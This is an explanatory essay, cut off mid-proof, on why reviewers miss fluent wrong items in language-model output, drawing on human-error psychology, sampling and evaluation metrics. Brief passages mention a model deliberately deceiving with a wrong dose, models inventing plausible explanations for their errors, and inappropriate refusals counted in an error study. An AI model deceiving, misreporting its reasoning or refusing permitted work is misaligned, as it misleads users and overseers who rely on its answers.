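# Plausible substitution errors in language models and why reviewers miss them

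## Types of human error and the review of AI output

A language model makes a plausible substitution error when it replaces the correct item with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, a neighbouring year, or a real citation that has nothing to do with the claim. The sentence remains fluent, so it gives the reader no hint of the error. Psychologists were classifying comparable errors in people decades before chatbots existed, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from their work.

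Other failures are obvious. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsense. In one reply, quoted in Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), it invited the user to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an update had introduced a bug, and the company reported normal operation less than eight hours after it began to investigate. In late August 2025, misconfigured servers caused an error during text generation that corrupted some of the output from Anthropic's Claude, InfoQ (2025) reported.

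A language model asked about the Chernobyl disaster might return a clear paragraph on the reactor, the failed test and the evacuation, but date the explosion to 1985 instead of 1986. A reader who does not know the date has no reason to question it. People make such errors too. James Reason, the psychologist whose classification of human error is among the best known, gave the right year in one chapter of his book *A Life in Error* and 1985 in another. In *Error Messages*, the reviewer Darby (2014) listed the wrong year among three possible absent-minded slips "by the author or editor".

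### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Darby quotes Reason's working definition of an error, which covers any planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal, unless the failure is due to chance. A pedestrian struck by falling space debris has therefore made no error. Luck does not make an action correct either, as when a golfer's sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green.

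A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan. Reason's favourite example is from the early 1970s, when he was making tea, his cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. A lapse is forgetting part of a correct plan. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason gives the example of a letter that its writer meant to post but left on the hall table. A mistake, in the technical sense, is a plan that was wrong from the start, however well the person follows it.

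Reason's *Human Error* (1990) set out this scheme and combined it with three levels of performance taken from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) recounts how Rasmussen and a colleague watched experienced electricians look for faults. Much of the time the electricians just used their tools. When that was not enough, they applied a rule from experience, and when they had no rule, they reasoned from what they knew about electronics. At the skill-based level, people act by routine with little conscious control, and they slip, as Reason did with the teapot. At the rule-based level, they notice a problem and apply a ready-made solution, which may be the wrong one. For example, when a lamp goes dark, its owner might change the bulb because that has always worked, although the fault is in the fuse. At the knowledge-based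 level, they have no ready solution and must reason their way to one, which can also go wrong. A guest in a rented flat might study an unfamiliar boiler, conclude that a certain valve controls the heating, and shut off the hot water instead.

Reason also gives examples from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjustment makes a knowledge-based mistake.

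These labels describe a person's thinking, which the finished document may not show. A chart that reads "5 mg" looks the same whether the physician's pen slipped or the physician believed that 5 was right. Panko raises this difficulty for spreadsheets, because Rasmussen's observers saw the work as it happened, while an auditor who finds a bad formula afterwards can hardly tell which level produced it. Readers of AI output are usually in the auditor's position, and it is an open question how well categories based on human intentions fit a program at all.

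### When a habit takes over

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) built a theory of slips from about 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In his account, skilled action relies on schemas, which are organised units of memory that can direct movement. For example, the intention to drive home activates a parent schema, which activates child schemas for braking, steering and following the route. Each child schema runs when the situation matches its trigger conditions, but the match need not be exact, so errors can occur.

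Norman sorted slips by the stage at which things go wrong. Someone may specify the intended act too loosely and put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup whose opening is the same size. A schema may become active when it should not, or lose its activation partway through, as when a person looks into the refrigerator and can't remember why. Reason classifies such forgetting as a lapse. An active schema may also fire at the wrong moment. For example, a runner who was counting his steps and planning to greet a woman ahead of him said "Thirty-three" when she said "Good morning".

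The capture error is a fault of activation in which a familiar routine takes over from the intended one because the two share a sequence of steps. Norman's example is a drive to the fish store along a route almost identical to his route home. The detour has its own schema, which must be active at the right corner. If that schema is too weak at that moment, the stronger habit continues and the driver arrives home without fish. Another of his informants, counting pages at a copying machine after some days of card games, went "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King".

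Reason calls these errors strong habit intrusions and puts them at about 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips. Norman refused to give percentages for his own collection because observers are selective in what they write down, and the same doubt applies to any figure based on such records. In one such error, in 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck and killed six people. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* quotes a nurse who gave a patient co-codamol, the painkiller he had been on since admission, although his prescription had just changed to codeine. She had seen the word codeine, but she was busy and the older drug came to mind.

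Co-codamol is a wrong item of the right kind, and Reason offers a general explanation for why errors so often take this form. When inattention, forgetting or incomplete knowledge leaves a mental process under-specified, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. This guess is sensible and often correct.

### Substituted words in speech

Slips of the tongue follow a stricter pattern. *Speech Errors in Language Production* (Bencini, 2025) reports that when one word replaces another, nouns typically replace nouns and verbs replace verbs. The same holds when two words change places, as in "this spring has a seat in it". Norman, leading a conference discussion, once said that a talk revealed nothing of the "reputation" of the information when he meant its "representation". He pointed out that the wrong sentence was as grammatical and as meaningful as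 the right one.

When a speaker says the wrong word, it usually belongs to the same grammatical category as the intended one. In *Malapropisms and the Structure of the Mental Lexicon*, Fay and Cutler (1977) examined 397 word substitutions from a collection of more than 2,000 speech errors. They removed every case that might have come from a misplaced sound, a blend of two words or a similarity of meaning. That left 183 errors in which the wrong word only sounded like the right one, such as "equivocal" for "equivalent". In 99 per cent of these, the two words belonged to the same grammatical category. Fay and Cutler had excluded adverbs and prepositions, so the figure applies to nouns, verbs and adjectives. *The Analysis of Sentence Production* (Garrett, 1975) reports that 84 of 97 exchanges between whole words kept the word class. When speakers exchanged only parts of words, as in "a back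 trucking out" for "a truck backing out", 16 of 46 did. The constraint therefore seems to apply when a speaker picks a whole word for a slot in the sentence.

Typing is less constrained than speech. Language Log's *Linguistic capture errors* discusses a basketball fan who wrote "He player 47 minutes tonight", and argues that typists slip into familiar word endings in a way that speakers do not. One commenter objected that D and R are neighbours on the keyboard. A grammar checker can flag "He player" but has no grounds for flagging "equivocal".

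### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then uses a selection rule to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

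The rule for selecting each token has a large effect on the output. *Large Language Models*, a 2026 University of Washington lecture, shows three continuations of "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives "the capital of France". Random sampling from the whole distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", because a vast number of unlikely tokens together hold some of the probability. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the total probability such as 90 per cent, and gives a sensible remark about architecture.

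Developers can also set a temperature, T, which sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "the Chernobyl reactor exploded in" a model gives 0.90 to 1986, 0.08 to 1985 and 0.02 to 1987. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change, and about one reply in twelve will give 1985. At T = 0.5 the probability of 1985 falls to 0.008, and at T = 2 it rises to 0.21. The system is working as designed in all three cases. The gibberish of February 2024, by contrast, came from a bug that OpenAI located in the step that picks the tokens, where calculations on some configurations of graphics processors came out wrong.

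After pretraining, a model continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. They can then reward it for results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in capability come increasingly from post-training.

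Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used method of post-training. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The score is a proxy for the raters' opinion, and a rater who overlooks a wrong date may well prefer the answer that contains it.

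### Who checks the output, and how to count what they miss

Users do most of the review of AI output. They read an answer because they need it and seldom have the correct one to compare it with. Paid raters compare or grade answers for developers, often against written guidelines. Programmers review model-written code before they merge it into a product, and they can run tests as well as read the code. Developers also increasingly use language models, called LLM judges, to grade the output of other models or of people, because LLM judges are cheap and can grade far more text than any team of raters.

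The same few measures serve for all of them. In this invented example a reviewer checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct answer | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, here 60 of 100, or 60 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10 per cent. The 40 wrong answers the reviewer missed are escaped errors, and they make up 4.7 per cent of the 850 answers that passed. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate. False alarms waste time, and Reason observes that they also erode the trust operators place in their warning systems.

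When errors are rarer, a smaller share of the reviewer's flags are justified. If the same reviewer, with the same two rates, checks 1,000 answers from a better model that gets only 10 wrong, the reviewer catches 6 errors and raises 99 false alarms. About one flag in eighteen is then justified, compared with two in five in the first example.

Many automatic checks score how suspect an answer looks and flag answers that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To judge the score itself, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the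 six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The share of answers that are wrong does not affect the AUROC, so a check with a high AUROC can still give its users too many false alarms if errors are rare.

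## What a plausible substitution error is

A plausible substitution error is a wrong item in a model's output, such as a name, a number or an operator in a program, that is of the same kind as the right one. The text around it must still be well formed, so that the sentence parses or the program runs, and nothing in the output may indicate doubt.

"The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1985" meets all four conditions. "Exploded in graphite" does not, because graphite is the wrong kind of item, and most readers would notice. "Exploded the in 1985 in" is ungrammatical. "Exploded in 1985, I think, but check the year" has the same wrong date but includes a warning. The conditions cover only what a reader can see at that point in the text. If the same article gives 1986 two pages later, the wrong year is still a plausible substitution, because the reader has to compare the two passages to notice it.

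The definition assumes that a correct item exists, so an editor who knows the facts can fix the sentence by replacing only the wrong one. This is a useful test in doubtful cases.

Two items can be "of the same kind" to different degrees. Changing the date of a reactor accident to 1312 replaces one year with another, but few readers would accept it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which tests how well models grade answers, comes close to a working definition in its instructions for GPT-5, which are to replace a person with another real person, a number with a nearby number and a country with another country. The replacement should also be connected to the topic, such as someone who held the same title at a different time. The narrower the category that the two items share, the fewer clues a reader has that one has replaced the other.

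The field has no settled term for these errors, so "plausible substitution" is used here as a description. *Judging Against the Reference* calls its deliberate version a "plausible swap". *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) uses "completion-level errors" for plausible but wrong word choices. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) uses "semantic substitutions", which include cases where a document-reading model replaces a name with another of the same type. In *Shallow Errors*, a post on a personal blog, Voss contrasts "shallow" errors, which pass review, with "loud" ones such as a crash. One of Voss's examples is a translation program that translated "composability", a precise term in software design, as the German word for "combinability".

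### Six faulty versions of one instruction

Suppose a nurse asks a model to restate this clinic protocol: "Amoxicillin 250 mg by mouth every eight hours for seven days. Do not give to patients with a penicillin allergy." Here are six ways the model could get it wrong.

| Faulty output | Classification |
|---|---|
| The whole protocol, with 500 mg in place of 250 mg | Plausible substitution |
| The whole protocol, with "500 mg (I am not certain of this dose)" | Wrong item with visible doubt |
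| "Amoxicillin 250 mg by mouth every eight hours for seven days." | Omission |
| The whole protocol, plus "as the Hartwell trial of 2019 recommends", when no such trial exists | Fabrication |
| The whole protocol, plus "This will also cure a cold." | Repeated misconception |
| "Amoxicillin 250 mg mg by mouth mouth every every" | Breakdown |

Amoxicillin comes in both 250 mg and 500 mg capsules, so the wrong dose looks as ordinary as the right one. The output without the allergy warning reads just as smoothly and may do more harm. This omission is also a hidden error, but it contains no wrong item, so a reader can find it only by knowing what belongs there. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, distinguishes substitutions from omissions even for single characters. One speech system read "L I C" in a medical licence number as "L 1 C", which is a substitution. Another dropped the K from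 flight SK915, an omission that a listener might notice if they know that airline codes have two characters.

A fabrication is an item that does not exist. The nurse who searches for the Hartwell trial will find nothing, which exposes the error. A substituted item does exist, so a search finds it and seems to confirm it. The distinction is less clear for numbers, because every number exists. If a model makes up a death toll for an earthquake whose toll is on record, the error counts as a substitution, because an editor can restore the right figure. If nobody ever counted the dead, the error is better called a fabrication, since there is no right figure to restore.

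"Hallucination" is broader than either. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) uses the word for factual errors in text generated by a language model. It describes a benchmark that sorts hallucinations into six types: wrong entities, wrong relations, incompleteness, outdated information, overclaims and unverifiable statements. A wrong entity is usually a plausible substitution, while incompleteness is an omission. The term does not cover the same errors when a person makes them, such as a journalist who prints the wrong name.

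A repeated misconception is a falsehood that many people believe and that the model has learned from their writing. The term refers to an error's source, while "plausible substitution" refers to its form, so one error can be both. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia repeats a common misconception and also substitutes one city for another. The claim that an antibiotic cures colds is a misconception but not a substitution, because an editor could not correct it by replacing a single item.

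Deliberate deception could produce the same 500 mg output. *OntoPret* (2025) summarizes Reason's scheme, which separates intentional violations, such as a deliberate shortcut, from slips, lapses and mistakes. The distinction depends on intent, which a reader cannot determine from the sentence about amoxicillin. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or a change in its answers when it has something to gain.

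### Hard cases

In July 2013 David Kriesel, a German data scientist, found that a Xerox WorkCentre was changing the numbers on a construction plan. The copy gave one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room beside it as 14. In a cost table, 65 had become 85, which was noticed only because the costs should have been in ascending order. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* explains that text recognition was switched off and the fault was in the image compression. The software divided the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one patch per group to reuse across the page. Whenever it grouped a 6 with the 8s, the copy showed a crisp 8. A safer form of the technique also stores the differences between each patch and its replacement, but Xerox seems to have left that step out. On 12 August the company confirmed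 that the bug was eight years old and could occur at every compression setting. It had to provide a software fix for hundreds of thousands of machines.

These copies meet all four conditions. The substituted digits were sharp, unlike the blurred digits from a worn-out copier, which would alert a reader to a problem. The settings panel and the 300-page manual both carried a small notice about character substitution, but nothing on the page a builder would hold showed that a digit might be wrong. The case also shows that an error can meet the definition without involving a language model or anything resembling a belief or a plan.

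Citing a real paper for a claim it does not make is a plausible substitution error if another paper does make that claim. The title, authors and journal are all correct, so only someone who opens the paper will find the error. If no paper supports the claim, the claim itself is the error, and changing the citation will not fix it. *Plausibility as Failure* groups invented and misattributed sources as "referential errors", although checking a library catalogue will reveal only the invented ones.

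Code can pass its tests and still break a requirement. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, asked Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, for code that deletes every file importing all of several named software packages. Codex wrote correct code for 90 per cent of the prompts that named one or two packages, but its code wrongly deleted files for at least 80 per cent of those that named three or more. Some of these programs deleted any file that imported even one of the packages, and others checked only for the first package in the list. Both kinds of program would pass a test on a folder with one file that imports all the packages and one that imports none of them. The program that deletes on any match contains a plausible substitution, because it has an "or" where an "and" belongs. Checking only the first package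 is an omission, because the program leaves out part of the condition.

A right answer can also rest on wrong reasoning. A model might say that 1900 had 365 days because century years are never leap years, a rule that fails for 2000. This output contains an error only if the reader asked for the explanation as well as the number of days. That error is hidden, but it is wrong logic rather than a swapped item. If the model had instead used the correct rule, that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but written 300 for 400, the explanation would contain a plausible substitution and the answer for 1900 would still be right.

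### Slips and mistakes in models

The definition applies to a photocopier, but it is less clear that "slip" and "mistake" apply to a machine, because both terms refer to a plan. The argument for using them begins with errors that look human.

Jones and Steinhardt built prompts to provoke errors matching four biases known from psychology. In one experiment, they placed an irrelevant, unfinished function before each of 164 programming problems. Codex solved 32.9 per cent of the problems without this function and between 2.4 and 10.6 per cent with it, depending on the function's last line. Codex copied that line into its own answer 81 per cent of the time. They likened this to the framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same choice when it is worded differently.

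Another of their experiments produced errors like that of Norman's driver, who goes home without the fish. Jones and Steinhardt assumed that programmers more often square numbers and then add them than add numbers and then square the sum. They tested 12 such pairs of operations. When the prompt asked for the rarer order, accuracy dropped from 50 to 17 per cent, and where the reversal led to errors, 75 per cent of the outputs were the solution in the common order. When asked to square a sum, Codex correctly named the function "square_sum" but then added the squares.

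They also asked Codex for functions whose names contradicted their purpose, such as one named "product_plus_2" that adds its inputs. Codex solved fewer than 5 per cent of these problems, though it had solved all of them without the misleading names. In up to 80 per cent of cases it wrote the function that the name described. People do something similar when they answer an easier question than the one they were asked, which psychologists call attribute substitution.

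These experiments are dated, because the models were much weaker than today's. When Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 a misleading figure before asking it to estimate a quantity such as the length of the Mississippi, its estimate often moved towards that figure, as people's estimates do, but on average 41 per cent of its answers were gibberish. Jones and Steinhardt also designed the prompts to cause errors, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and they did not measure how often each order of operations occurred in the training data.

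Newer evidence comes from puzzles that let researchers separate finding a rule from applying it. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) gave 200 of these puzzles to 80 undergraduates and four language models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce the next grid. In one puzzle, ice melts where it touches hot water. One of the researchers checked every answer by hand and identified those that followed the right rule but had one or two wrong cells. The students answered once and the models answered 12 times, and the table gives the average over single answers. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

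| | Exactly right | Right if small slips are forgiven | Slips among right or nearly right answers | Slips among all answers not exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 58.4% | 69.0% | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.6% | 13.1% | 35% | 5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 17.0% | 18.9% | 10% | 2% |

When Gemini 3 Pro came close to the right grid, it still got the answer wrong in about a third of cases, more than twice as often as the students. This is good evidence that a model can apply the right rule and still get the details wrong. Such small slips made up only a minor share of either model's failures on these puzzles. The larger failures don't show that the models missed the rule, because when the prompt asked for an analogy, Gemini 3 Pro's description captured the rule for 91.5 per cent of the puzzles and GPT 5.2's for 79.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues observe that a solver who has found a plausible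 analogy may still need to work out further details, and must then fill in the grid without error. The larger failures could come from either step. Newer versions of both models have since been released, so these rates are already dated.

Students and models also made different kinds of slips. Students forgot to erase an object from its old position, or lost one cell from the tail of a fish. Gemini 3 Pro shifted the upper part of a tower of cups one column to the right, a mistake that a person looking at the picture is unlikely to make. But the model wrote its answer as rows of numbers, where the same slip is one extra zero in each of the first 13 rows. An error can therefore be obvious in one format and hard to notice in another.

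*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that come from wrong rules rather than careless execution. The researchers used an older set of grid puzzles and filtered the human answers for those more likely to come from a misunderstanding. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solved the puzzle. The researchers kept an edit only if the altered program reproduced the wrong answer exactly. These edits explained about half of the wrong human answers and 52 to 63 per cent of the models' wrong answers.

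The most common error among both people and models was applying the right operation to a target chosen by the wrong feature. In one puzzle the rule was to colour the odd shape red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, a choice that fitted the first two examples but not the third. Such errors amount to plausible substitutions inside a rule. They made up 45 per cent of the explained errors in people and just over 60 per cent in the two most accurate model set-ups. LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the edits. For errors from those two set-ups, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

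However, people and models did not fail on the same puzzles. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the puzzles in the same order of difficulty. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between human and model accuracy in everyday reasoning, but that figure compares averages for whole categories of question and is for the best-fitting of several models. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), two methods made a model's memory for digits fail at lengths closer to those where human memory fails, but the model still got different digits wrong than people did.

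The main objection to using the human terms is that a slip requires an intention. Reason's physician who writes 5 milligrams meant to write 0.5, and the slip is the difference between the two doses. Panko's auditor cannot see what a spreadsheet's creator meant, but the creator did mean something. A model that produces "1985" may have had no separate plan for the year to depart from.

One reply is that many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can serve as the plan. If the reasoning reaches option B but the final line gives option C, the model has failed to carry out its plan, and "slip" seems a fair description. But Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that models can invent plausible explanations for their errors, so the written plan may not be what produced the answer. Many answers also come without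 any written reasoning.

Schneier and Sanders argue more broadly against comparing model errors to human ones. Human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. Human errors also increase with tiredness and often come with an admission of ignorance. Model errors, they argue, are spread across topics almost at random, and the model sounds equally confident on all of them. They concede some similarities. Models are sensitive to the wording of a question, as people are in opinion polls, and also favour familiar place names.

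The claim about randomness has not held up well. Models in the study by LeGris and colleagues tended to find the same puzzles hard, which would not happen if their errors were random. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared mathematical errors by meaning and found that models' errors clustered more tightly than people's, though it measured how similar the errors were, not how they were spread over topics. The point about confidence matters more here, because a plausible substitution lacks the sign of doubt that a person gives by saying "I'm not sure." On present evidence, model errors often look like human errors but occur where a human colleague would not have gone wrong. A reviewer who checks only the parts that a person would find difficult may therefore miss them.

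### Asking the model again

Nobody can observe a model's intention directly, so a practical substitute is to ask the same question again in a fresh conversation. If the model then answers correctly, the error resembles a slip, because the model can evidently produce the right item. If the error recurs, it resembles a mistake.

In the earlier invented example, a model gave 1986 with probability 0.90 and 1985 with probability 0.08. A user who gets 1985 and asks again will get the right year nine times out of ten. If the probability of 1985 were 0.80, most further tries would repeat it, and we would naturally say the model has the date wrong. At 0.50, we couldn't clearly say that the model has the date right or wrong, and there is no mathematical boundary between the two cases.

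The user should also count how often the error returns, not just check whether it does. Even if the probability of 1985 is only 0.08, there is a 57 per cent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of seeing it at least once in ten further tries.

GPT 5.2's results on ARCANA fall in this middle ground. The model got 48 per cent of the puzzles exactly right at least once in 12 tries, but only 17 per cent of its individual answers were exactly right. On the puzzles it solved at least once, about a third of its tries succeeded. The failed tries on those puzzles are hard to call slips, because nearly all of them had more than one or two wrong cells, but they are also hard to call mistakes, because the model solved the same puzzles on other tries.

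Repeating a prompt to see whether an error recurs can also mislead, because recurrence depends partly on how much randomness there is in the process, whatever the cause of the error. With greedy decoding, a model will normally repeat every error, including one where the right answer was almost as probable. Jones and Steinhardt used greedy decoding for Codex, so repeating their prompts would not show which errors were of this kind. Similarly, two models of Xerox scanner had the same bug, but one made identical errors on every run while the other produced different wrong numbers each time.

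Ignorance can also look like a slip. A model that has no information about an obscure botanist's birthday may give a different date each time it is asked. Each wrong date disappears, but the correct one never appears consistently. An error that disappears when the question is repeated therefore suggests a slip only if the correct answer replaces it.

A recurring error also doesn't prove that the model has learned something false, because the prompt may be causing it. A misleading function name can produce the same wrong program every time, and a neutral name may fix it. Repeats within one conversation are even weaker evidence, because the model's earlier answer is now part of its input. In EVA-Bench, one voice agent gave the facility code IXC as IXP in two consecutive turns, which shouldn't be counted as two independent tries. People repeat slips too. For example, someone who has just moved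 house may drive to the old address several times in a week despite knowing the new one.

### Categories built from the errors themselves

Some researchers sort the errors that models make instead of using the human categories. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, a language model received the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The model listed the steps a correct answer needed, found the first major error and gave it a short label. The same model then grouped the labels into categories over several rounds and assigned every failure to one of them.

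The result has 17 categories. The largest, at 15.6 per cent, is leaving out a required element, such as part of the question or a detail the user asked for. Misread instructions follow at 11.5 per cent and faulty logic at 9.1 per cent. Inappropriate refusals account for 1.4 per cent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sorted failures by the missing skill, not by what a reader would see, so none of their categories corresponds to plausible substitution. A wrong name might count as an incorrect identification (9.0 per cent) or as a factual error (5.7 per cent), which also includes fabrications. A wrong number might be a computation error (8.5 per cent) or a failed unit conversion (1.8 per cent). Together with wrongly chosen answer options and wrong names or symbols in code, these categories make up about a third of the failures. This third is not an estimate of the share of substitutions, because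 each category also contains other kinds of error, and a misread instruction can lead to a swapped item too. The figures also leave out many simple extraction tasks, whose output may be only names and numbers, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues favoured tasks whose outputs include some explanation.

One category, answer selection errors (4.4 per cent), does bear on the debate about slips because it includes cases in which the model reasons correctly and then picks the wrong option. These cases are close to Reason's idea of a good plan badly carried out, and the category emerged without any instruction to look for slips.

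To check the sorting, the researchers showed a second language model each failure with its assigned label and another picked at random. The model chose the assigned label 92 per cent of the time, but the test is lenient because a random label will often be plainly wrong. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) describes a more basic problem with such schemes, including ErrorAtlas. The number of categories partly reflects how finely researchers choose to divide the errors, and the underlying causes remain unobserved. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) builds categories in a similar way for agents that search and write reports. Its starting explanations include "incorrect entity binding", attaching information to the wrong person or thing, and "premature commitment", settling on an answer too early. The first describes an error and the second a possible cause of it, yet each faulty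 passage receives only one main label.

Newspaper corrections record both the wrong and the right wording, which makes it easier to sort errors by form. Iwamoto and colleagues collected 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 concerned a wrong word or name, 79 a wrong number, date or unit, 30 a whole phrase, and only 4 grammar. For example, Nikkei had printed Washington State instead of Oregon, sales instead of operating profit, and June 2020 instead of June 2021. Most of the 200 word and number errors look like plausible substitutions, as one would expect after proofreaders had removed the visible errors. The sample includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

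Iwamoto and colleagues then applied the same categories to 620 wrong answers from language models. The models, too, often gave another name of the same type, such as a different former prime minister in place of Shinzo Abe, and their wrong numbers usually had as many digits as the right ones. But wrong units, numbers out by a factor such as a thousand, and names written with the wrong characters for the right sound, which together made up 21 per cent of the newspaper's corrections, occurred only once among the 620 answers. The comparison is rough, because 375 of the answers came from a benchmark whose makers had deliberately induced the errors, and short answers to questions differ from news reports. Japanese writers make the character errors because they type a word by its sound and then choose among the characters that share it, a step language models don't have.

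## How language models come to make plausible substitutions

During pretraining, a language model processes many sentences in which a city's name follows "was born in". All of them make city names more likely in that position, but only the few about a particular person make the right city more likely for that person. If those are missing or rare, the model still produces a city, and it may well be the wrong one.

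*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model completes a factual statement in three steps, taken from earlier work by Geva and colleagues. A model consists of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers add information about Obama to the numbers for his name. The middle layers pass some of this information to the last word, "of", through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. The upper layers then extract a city, and Honolulu gets a high probability. For an obscure person, the middle layers have little information to pass on. Cheang and colleagues found that the probability then spreads over many possible answers, such as several names for someone's father.

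### A worked example

Suppose a model is about to name the city where a minor composer was born. It assigns the right city a probability of 0.55 and three other cities 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. A hundred unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally, at 0.001 each. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the selection rule affects the errors.

If the program samples from these probabilities as they are, it picks something other than the right city 45 per cent of the time. The three wrong cities account for 35 of those 45 percentage points, so 78 per cent of the errors replace the right city with another city.

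At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results. The right city's 0.55 becomes 0.3025, the squares for the three wrong cities sum to 0.0433, and those for the hundred unrelated tokens sum to 0.0001. The total is 0.3459, so the error rate is 0.0434 / 0.3459, or about 12.5 per cent. Only one error in 434 is now an unrelated token. The table also shows a higher temperature and nucleus sampling, which here keeps only the four cities.

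| Setting | Right city | Wrong city | Unrelated token | Wrong cities as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 15.1% | 20.7% | 64.3% | 24% |
| Temperature 1 | 55% | 35% | 10% | 78% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.03% | 99.8% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus sampling at 90% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 100% |

Both ways of suppressing nonsense reduce the total number of errors, but almost all the remaining errors are wrong cities. Nucleus sampling makes a wrong city slightly more likely, because it redistributes the probability of the unrelated tokens among the cities.

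The example assumes that the right city is the most likely answer to begin with. If the right city had a probability of 0.15 and a wrong one 0.55, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the error rate from 85 to 93.5 per cent, and greedy decoding would give the wrong city every time. In practice, a wrong answer is sometimes the most likely one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each of a set of trivia questions. On some questions the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, on others a right and a wrong answer were about equally common, and on others it gave more than ten different answers. Lower temperatures generally produced less truthful answers across the repeated tries.

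A name may also take several tokens, and each one limits what can follow. Once a model has produced "New", it can continue with York, Orleans or Delhi, but not Boston. Models that write out their reasoning may settle on an answer long before they state it. When they do state it, the probability of the final token mostly reflects the reasoning the model has already written. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that for one model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), high confidence at the answer token was a sign of a right answer when reasoning was switched off, but of a wrong answer when it was switched on. This reversal within a single model appeared only at that size.

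### Facts that the training text rarely repeats

The worked example takes the probabilities as given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why pretraining leaves so much probability on wrong answers. They prove that a model that fits its training text well must make errors about facts it has no way of learning, even if every sentence in that text is true.

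The proof compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Half of the statements to judge are true ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then show that

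err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong. The letters stand for "is it valid?"
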